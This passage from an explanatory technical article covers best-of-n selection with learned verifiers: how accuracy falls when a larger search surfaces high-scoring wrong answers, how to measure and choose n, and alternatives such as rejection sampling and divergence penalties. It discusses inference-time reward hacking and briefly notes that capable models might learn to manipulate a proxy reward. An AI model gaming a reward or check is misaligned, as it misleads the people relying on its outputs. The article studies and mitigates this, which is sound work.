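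The proof and the forecast are compatible because the proof covers every verifier that could have produced the measurements, including very strange ones, and concerns the limit of infinite n. The forecast concerned a few actual reward models over a finite range, averaged over many prompts, and these happened to behave smoothly. Even a test at 60,000 candidates would probably miss one-in-a-million traps, since only about 6% of the searches would contain one. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating, partly because more capable models might learn to manipulate the proxy. A fitted curve is reasonable evidence slightly beyond its measured range, for the same generator, verifier and kind of problem.

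Verifiers that perform alike at small n can differ at larger n. On one GSM8K question, Dorner and colleagues found that different verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to 3 candidates and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, verifiers based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed the same with few candidates and differed only with more.

### Falls, plateaus and gains in later work

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a clear fall in robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, a robot-control model proposed n short sequences of movements in a simulated environment, and a physics simulator with deliberately added errors acted as the verifier. In one group of tasks involving human safety, the share of attempts completed without a safety violation fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75. Over all 60 task cases and three kinds of error, however,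 it rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier.

The 12-point fall is weak evidence, because with 50 attempts at each n it is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the authors picked out that group because it showed the effect. A second analysis is more convincing. The authors replayed saved decisions with 75 candidates each, using only the first n and choosing the most promising candidate among those the verifier predicted to be safe. The number of chosen actions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. Since the situations were the same, the larger pool must have caused the increase. The robot also selects again every five control steps, up to 40 times per attempt, so 75 candidates per decision involves much more search than 75 candidates for one maths problem.

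In Dorner and colleagues' full-dataset tests on GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The verifiers were ordinary Qwen3 models prompted to rate each answer from 0 to 10, with five ratings averaged. With more candidates, best-of-n caught up with a method that keeps sampling until an answer reaches a set score, and the two met at the level Dorner and colleagues' theory predicts for large n. The coarse scale probably helps prevent a fall. When many answers get full marks, best-of-n picks among them at random, and accuracy settles at the share of them that are correct. A trained verifier with a finely graded score always has a single top answer, so a larger search keeps moving towards rarer and more extreme answers.

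More candidates can even make verification easier. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write up to 200 answers per question and check each one 50 times. They looked only at questions for which at least one candidate was correct, which removes the benefit of rising coverage. Accuracy on those questions rose with the number of candidates, even though there were more wrong answers to reject. They attribute this to larger pools being more likely to contain a correct answer with clear and complete reasoning, which the verifier can recognise. On one competition problem, 124 of the 200 answers gave the same wrong result and none of these scored above 36%, while the single correct answer scored 98%.

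This is the case in which correct answers have the heavier upper tail. It does not contradict the declines measured elsewhere, and 200 candidates is only half the number at which accuracy peaked in the 2021 results. Zhao and colleagues also left out questions that a majority vote already answered correctly, so the result applies to the harder questions in each benchmark. Fifty checks per answer average out random checking errors, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

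An older experiment suggests that a verifier's training can change which answers it ranks highest. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two verifiers based on GPT-4 on 500 MATH problems. One learned from final answers, much like the 2021 verifier, and the other from human labels for each step of a solution. With 1,860 candidates per problem, the step-level verifier reached 78.2% and the final-answer verifier 72.4%. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer and needs no verifier, reached 69.6%. The step-level verifier's lead widened as n grew.

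Part of the lead may come from how the researchers chose solutions for labelling. They repeatedly searched for wrong solutions that the current step-level verifier scored highly, had people mark the mistakes, and retrained the verifier on the results. Its training data therefore included many of the high-scoring wrong solutions that a large search would find. The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of step labels.

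In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained verifiers on identical solutions, using labels from the large step-level verifier instead of people. Training on step labels still gave clearly better results than training on whole-solution labels when selecting among 500 candidates. Whole-solution labels were better when they came from the large verifier than from checking final answers, which supports the concern that training on solutions with faulty reasoning but correct answers harms a verifier. Choosing mostly convincing wrong solutions for training made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

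## Choosing how many candidates to sample and how to pick among them

The best n depends on the generator, the verifier and the kind of problem, so anyone who runs best-of-n has to measure it on their own system. They need to do this with problems that have known answers and were not used in training the verifier.

### Measuring the curve

Draw a large pool of N answers for each problem, score them all and label them right or wrong. Every smaller n can then reuse the same pool. Yano and colleagues simulated best-of-n 1,000 times for each n on the pools of 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had published. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, skipped the simulation and calculated the average over all possible draws exactly. To do this, sort a problem's answers from the lowest score to the highest, and let cᵢ be 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if not. Answer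 i wins a draw of n if the draw includes it and takes the other n − 1 from the i − 1 answers below it, so

$$\text{accuracy}(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} c_i\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

When answers tie on score, each gets the average c of the tied group. Replacing the cᵢ with scores gives the mean score of the winners. This mean and the estimate from the cᵢ are both worth plotting against n, along with coverage.

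The pool should be several times larger than the largest n of interest, so that no problem's result depends on the pool's single top-scoring answer.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of problems, so a larger pool of candidates does not reduce it. The highest point of a noisy curve also tends to overstate the true accuracy there. Gui and colleagues therefore count a fall from the peak only if its confidence interval, adjusted for having picked the highest point, excludes zero. By that standard, none of their eight curves fell within 256 candidates when four reward models scored questions with answers on MATH-500 and GSM8K. When one of these models was given the MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and had dropped 6 points by 256. There was no clear fall when a masked question was put in the usual place. A formatting mistake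 in the verifier's input can evidently cause overoptimization, so it helps to rule one out before attributing a fall to the verifier itself.

If accuracy falls while the mean verifier score of the selected answers rises, the system is overoptimizing, and a smaller n or a different selection rule will help. If accuracy levels off while coverage rises, the generator is producing new correct answers but the verifier doesn't rank them first, so more samples cost money without lowering accuracy. If both curves rise but the gap between them widens, more samples still help, but the verifier fails to select a correct answer on a growing share of the problems that the generator can solve. Iyengar reports a very large gap on MATH, where majority voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers stalled near 43% while coverage reached 98%. It also helps to plot easy and hard problems separately, since an average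 can hide a fall in accuracy on one group.

Gui and colleagues also propose a quick check that compares the accuracy of each problem's top-scoring answers with that of all its answers. If the top answers do worse, they choose a cap on n using half of the data and test it on the other half. In public data with 32 answers per problem, the top answers rarely did worse, and only in code generation. The check predicted where a cap would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. But it can miss serious overoptimization. In the earlier example with 0.1% traps, the top 1% of answers are 90% correct, compared with 20% of all answers, yet best-of-1,000 is right only 37% of the time.

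### Choosing n from labelled data

A sensible choice is the smallest n whose accuracy is within noise of the curve's maximum, confirmed on problems that were not used to choose it.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer an algorithm for finding the peak, called HedgeTune. It converts each verifier score to a quantile u, the share of the generator's answers that score lower. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at quantile u, best-of-n earns the integral of r(u)nuⁿ⁻¹. At a peak the derivative with respect to n is zero, so HedgeTune solves

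$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

Raising n slightly gives more weight to answers whose verifier scores are above the e^(−1/n) quantile and less to those below it. At n = 100, this threshold is the 99th percentile. The best n is the one at which this shift neither raises nor lowers the expected true reward.

For ordinary best-of-n, the algorithm adds little to reading the peak off the measured curve. It is more useful for soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With a λ of 0 the verifier has no effect, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. An intermediate value can help when a few traps score only slightly above many correct answers, because each trap is then only slightly more likely to be picked than each correct answer. In one synthetic test, among the top 5% of answers, those with higher scores had lower true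 reward. Soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 candidates onwards.

HedgeTune needs true rewards for a calibration set. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger but slower model could supply them. The tuned setting would then inherit that model's mistakes.

### Does the curve have only one peak?

HedgeTune relies on a theorem in the same paper, which states that as n grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. If that were true, anyone who saw accuracy start to fall could stop measuring. The theorem requires the reward to be bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere, and the selection rule to shift weight towards higher scores in a regular way, as best-of-n does.

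A simple reward meets all these conditions and breaks the theorem. Suppose that answers are correct if their score lies between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 1%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n then has accuracy

$$(0.6^n - 0.5^n) + (1 - 0.99^n)$$

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 7 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 11% | 13% | 8.8% | 63% | 98% |

Accuracy rises, falls and rises again as the number of candidates grows. Someone who stopped at the first decline would settle for 13% accuracy. HedgeTune's equation has two solutions here, one near the small peak at 2 candidates and one near the trough at 7, and a root-finder could return either.

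The error is in the last step of the proof. Khalaf and colleagues multiply the reward by 1/n + ln u, the relative change in the weight at u, and apply a theorem about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign. But this function changes with n, and the point where it changes sign moves from u = 0.61 at n = 2 to u = 0.87 at n = 7.

Gui and colleagues prove a correct version, in which the best-of-n accuracy curve has at most as many turning points as r(u). If r(u) has a single peak, accuracy does too, so it is safe to stop increasing n when accuracy first declines. In the counterexample, both r(u) and accuracy turn twice.

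Averaging over problems can add turning points to the accuracy curve even if each problem's curve has at most one. Suppose that on half of a test set 50% of answers are correct and 5% are traps, wrong answers that the verifier scores above every correct one. On the other half, only 0.1% are correct and the verifier makes no mistakes. Average accuracy is 39% at 4 candidates, about 5% at 80 and nearly 50% at 5,000. Real test sets are rarely this extreme, but they normally mix easy and hard problems, so it is safer to measure accuracy over the full range of n that the compute budget allows.

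### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that chooses n separately for each problem and doesn't require known correct answers. After at least 32 candidates have been sampled, the rule fits a mixture of two Gaussians to their scores. It treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the lower group has the larger spread, the rule estimates n*, the number of candidates at which the top-scoring wrong answer is expected to score as high as the top-scoring correct one. Sampling stops once the number of candidates reaches n*, and the system returns the top-scoring answer so far. The rule requires at least 32 candidates because the approximation used to estimate n* is unreliable for smaller samples.

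With the RAMO reward model, best-of-n accuracy often fell as n grew. In those cases, the rule was more accurate than best-of-n and used far fewer samples. Where accuracy rose throughout, the rule brought no gain, as its authors expected.

The rule assumes that the scores form two roughly Gaussian groups and that the better-scoring group is the correct one. A hard problem can easily violate this. If 0.5% of answers are correct, 85% of pools of 32 contain no correct answer, and the mixture then splits the wrong answers into two groups. The rule can also miss rare traps. If 0.1% of answers are traps, 97% of pools of 32 contain none, so the curves fitted to those pools carry no information about them. The rule is best used to save computation on a verifier whose score distributions somebody has already checked against labels.

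### Taking the first good answer instead of the best one

Best-of-n keeps looking for a higher score after it has found a good answer, which gives traps more chances to appear. Rejection sampling draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. In the trap example, with the threshold just below the correct answers' scores, the first accepted answer is right 99.5% of the time, the same as a random pick among accepted answers. Finding it takes five samples on average. Best-of-5 is right 67% of the time, and best-of-n doesn't exceed 97% at any n.

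Dorner and colleagues give the general formulas. With π the share of correct answers, and T and F the shares of correct and wrong answers that the threshold accepts,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}, \qquad \text{average samples} = \frac{1}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

Rejection sampling is provably at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples if the verifier's ROC curve on the problem is concave. As rejection sampling's acceptance threshold gets stricter and best-of-n's n gets larger, both methods approach the same accuracy limit, which depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its origin. Rejection sampling can therefore approach this limit with fewer samples, but it cannot exceed it.

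The proof doesn't apply to the trap example, because its curve is non-concave, and the advantage there depends on the threshold. If the threshold were higher than the scores of the correct answers, only traps would pass, and accuracy would be 0%. Like n, the threshold needs to be tuned on labelled problems.

In Dorner and colleagues' tests on GSM8K and MATH500, rejection sampling outperformed best-of-n at small average budgets, but best-of-n caught up at larger ones. Rejection sampling had this early lead even though they stopped after 25 samples and counted the problem as failed if the verifier had accepted none. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that on Countdown, a number puzzle, taking the first answer above a threshold needed only about two draws and beat adaptive majority voting at any budget.

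Stopping at the first accepted candidate has the drawback that samples must be generated one after another, and a hard problem may need many. Iyengar found that this method matched the success of a fixed plan on CodeContests with a 5–25% smaller budget. Using the leftover budget on unsolved problems raised success by 0.56 points on average. When a system has to generate its candidates in parallel, voting among high-scoring answers is another way to avoid selecting a single bad answer. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), best-of-128 trailed score-weighted voting by more than 10 points.

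### Penalising unusual answers

If a verifier is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, a selection rule can penalize such answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on ordinary answers from the generator to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network's predictions are worse for unusual answers, so its squared error measures how unusual an answer is. The final score is the reward minus a multiple of this error. Training the network requires sample problems but no labels for which answers are correct.

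The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

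On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall, but the penalty alone did almost as well as the penalty and reward combined. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult and mostly non-mathematical tasks, adding the reward to the penalty made selection clearly worse. The reward model, OASST, was trained on general human preferences between chatbot answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the penalty would help a verifier trained on correctness.

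Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 answers to a long, wrong solution that did not use the requested answer format. The penalty moved that solution to 996th place and a short, correct and properly formatted one from 976th to first. A simple format check might give some of the same gain.

The weight of the penalty also affects accuracy. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 76.0% with a weight of 0.4 and 81.0% with 0.8. But a heavy penalty could lower accuracy on hard problems, where the correct answer may be the unusual one.

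Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit the whole distribution of selected answers instead of penalising individual answers. Their method uses a form of rejection sampling to penalise the χ² divergence from the generator. Both the χ² and KL divergences depend on the factor by which selection raises an answer's probability. Over the selected answers, the χ² divergence is the average of this factor minus 1, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm. For best-of-n the average factor is n²/(2n − 1), which is about 200 at n = 400, while the KL divergence is about 5 nats. A χ² penalty therefore discourages heavy selection much more strongly than a KL penalty does.

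They prove that, in their setting, best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows, while their method does not overoptimize however large n becomes. On GSM8K with the same OASST model, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but did not fall under their method. Yu and colleagues, who share an author with this paper, call the method too conservative because it rarely beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. It mainly helps people who cannot tune n reliably, although they must then choose the strength of the penalty instead.

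### Scoring finished answers or pruning partial ones

A verifier can also score solutions while the generator is still writing them. In step-level beam search, the generator writes several versions of the next step, the verifier ranks the partial solutions, and only the highest-ranked ones continue. This reduces the computation used on bad beginnings, but the search can't return to a good beginning that the verifier ranked too low.

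Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared verifier-guided search with plain repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions. On GSM8K, search guided by a verifier of individual steps led by more than 20 points at one solution, but was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. Search guided by a verifier that predicts the final outcome showed the same reversal.

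The comparison does not hold computation equal, because the search wrote eight versions of each step for every solution it finished. Its lead at one solution therefore took far more computation than a single sample, and it fell behind at 32 solutions despite the extra computation. The researchers traced 77–89% of the failures of outcome-guided search to steps where the verifier discarded every workable partial solution. The deficit at 32 was larger on harder problems, and larger still when the training data excluded problems of the tested difficulty.

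These figures measure coverage, not selected accuracy. Repeated sampling produced a correct solution for more problems, but a verifier would still have to select it, and the experiment does not show which method would then return more correct answers. Pruning makes most sense when a system can generate only a few finished solutions and the problems resemble the verifier's training data. When the system can generate more, repeated sampling has the added advantage that a better verifier can rescore the finished answers later.

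### When to improve the verifier instead

At a given n, the gap between coverage and selected accuracy is the most that a better verifier could add to accuracy. If coverage is 40% and selected accuracy is 38%, the generator is the bottleneck, and it makes sense to try more samples or a stronger generator first. If coverage is 90% and selected accuracy has levelled off at 60%, the verifier is the bottleneck.

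The formula for rejection sampling shows how much accuracy depends on the verifier's errors. Suppose that 20% of answers are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 69% of accepted answers are correct, however many samples the system draws. If the verifier accepts only 5% of wrong answers, this rises to 82%, and if it accepts only 1%, to 96%.

Asking the same verifier again helps only if its mistakes vary. Iyengar compared a single call to a judge chosen at random from eight language-model judges with a majority vote over nine calls. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls added 4.8 points at 64 candidates. On MATH-500 they added essentially nothing, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. In general, extra calls lower the ceiling if they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger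 factor than that of correct ones.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a labelled pilot, usually with 8 to 64 answers per problem, to choose between samples, generators and verifier calls. It estimates how hard the problems are, how often the verifier errs and how much the errors overlap, and picks the plan with the highest predicted success for the budget. On new problems, its best variants came within 0.65 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. SPLIT ranks plans better than it forecasts accuracy. When the system returned the top-scoring software fix, SPLIT's forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple fitted curve.

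Changing the generator requires a new pilot. For 16 of 19 reward models, a fixed threshold let through more wrong answers from a 70B Llama model than from an 8B one. Resetting the threshold for each generator removed the difference.

A better verifier can still take little compute to run. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small verifier that considers all the candidates together when scoring each one, so it can use agreement between answers and similarities in their reasoning. It improved best-of-64 accuracy on maths benchmarks by up to 6% over strong baselines. A version that stops once any answer's score passes a threshold matched the baselines' accuracy in less than half the time.

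An exact check is better still, because selected accuracy then equals coverage and more samples can only help. Even a partial check can improve accuracy more than any number of extra samples. If a program could discard 90% of the traps in the earlier example, accuracy at 400 candidates would rise from 67% to 96%. Unit tests often look exact but aren't. Iyengar found that on the programming benchmark HumanEval, 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with only 1.5% of those from the much weaker Vicuna-7B.
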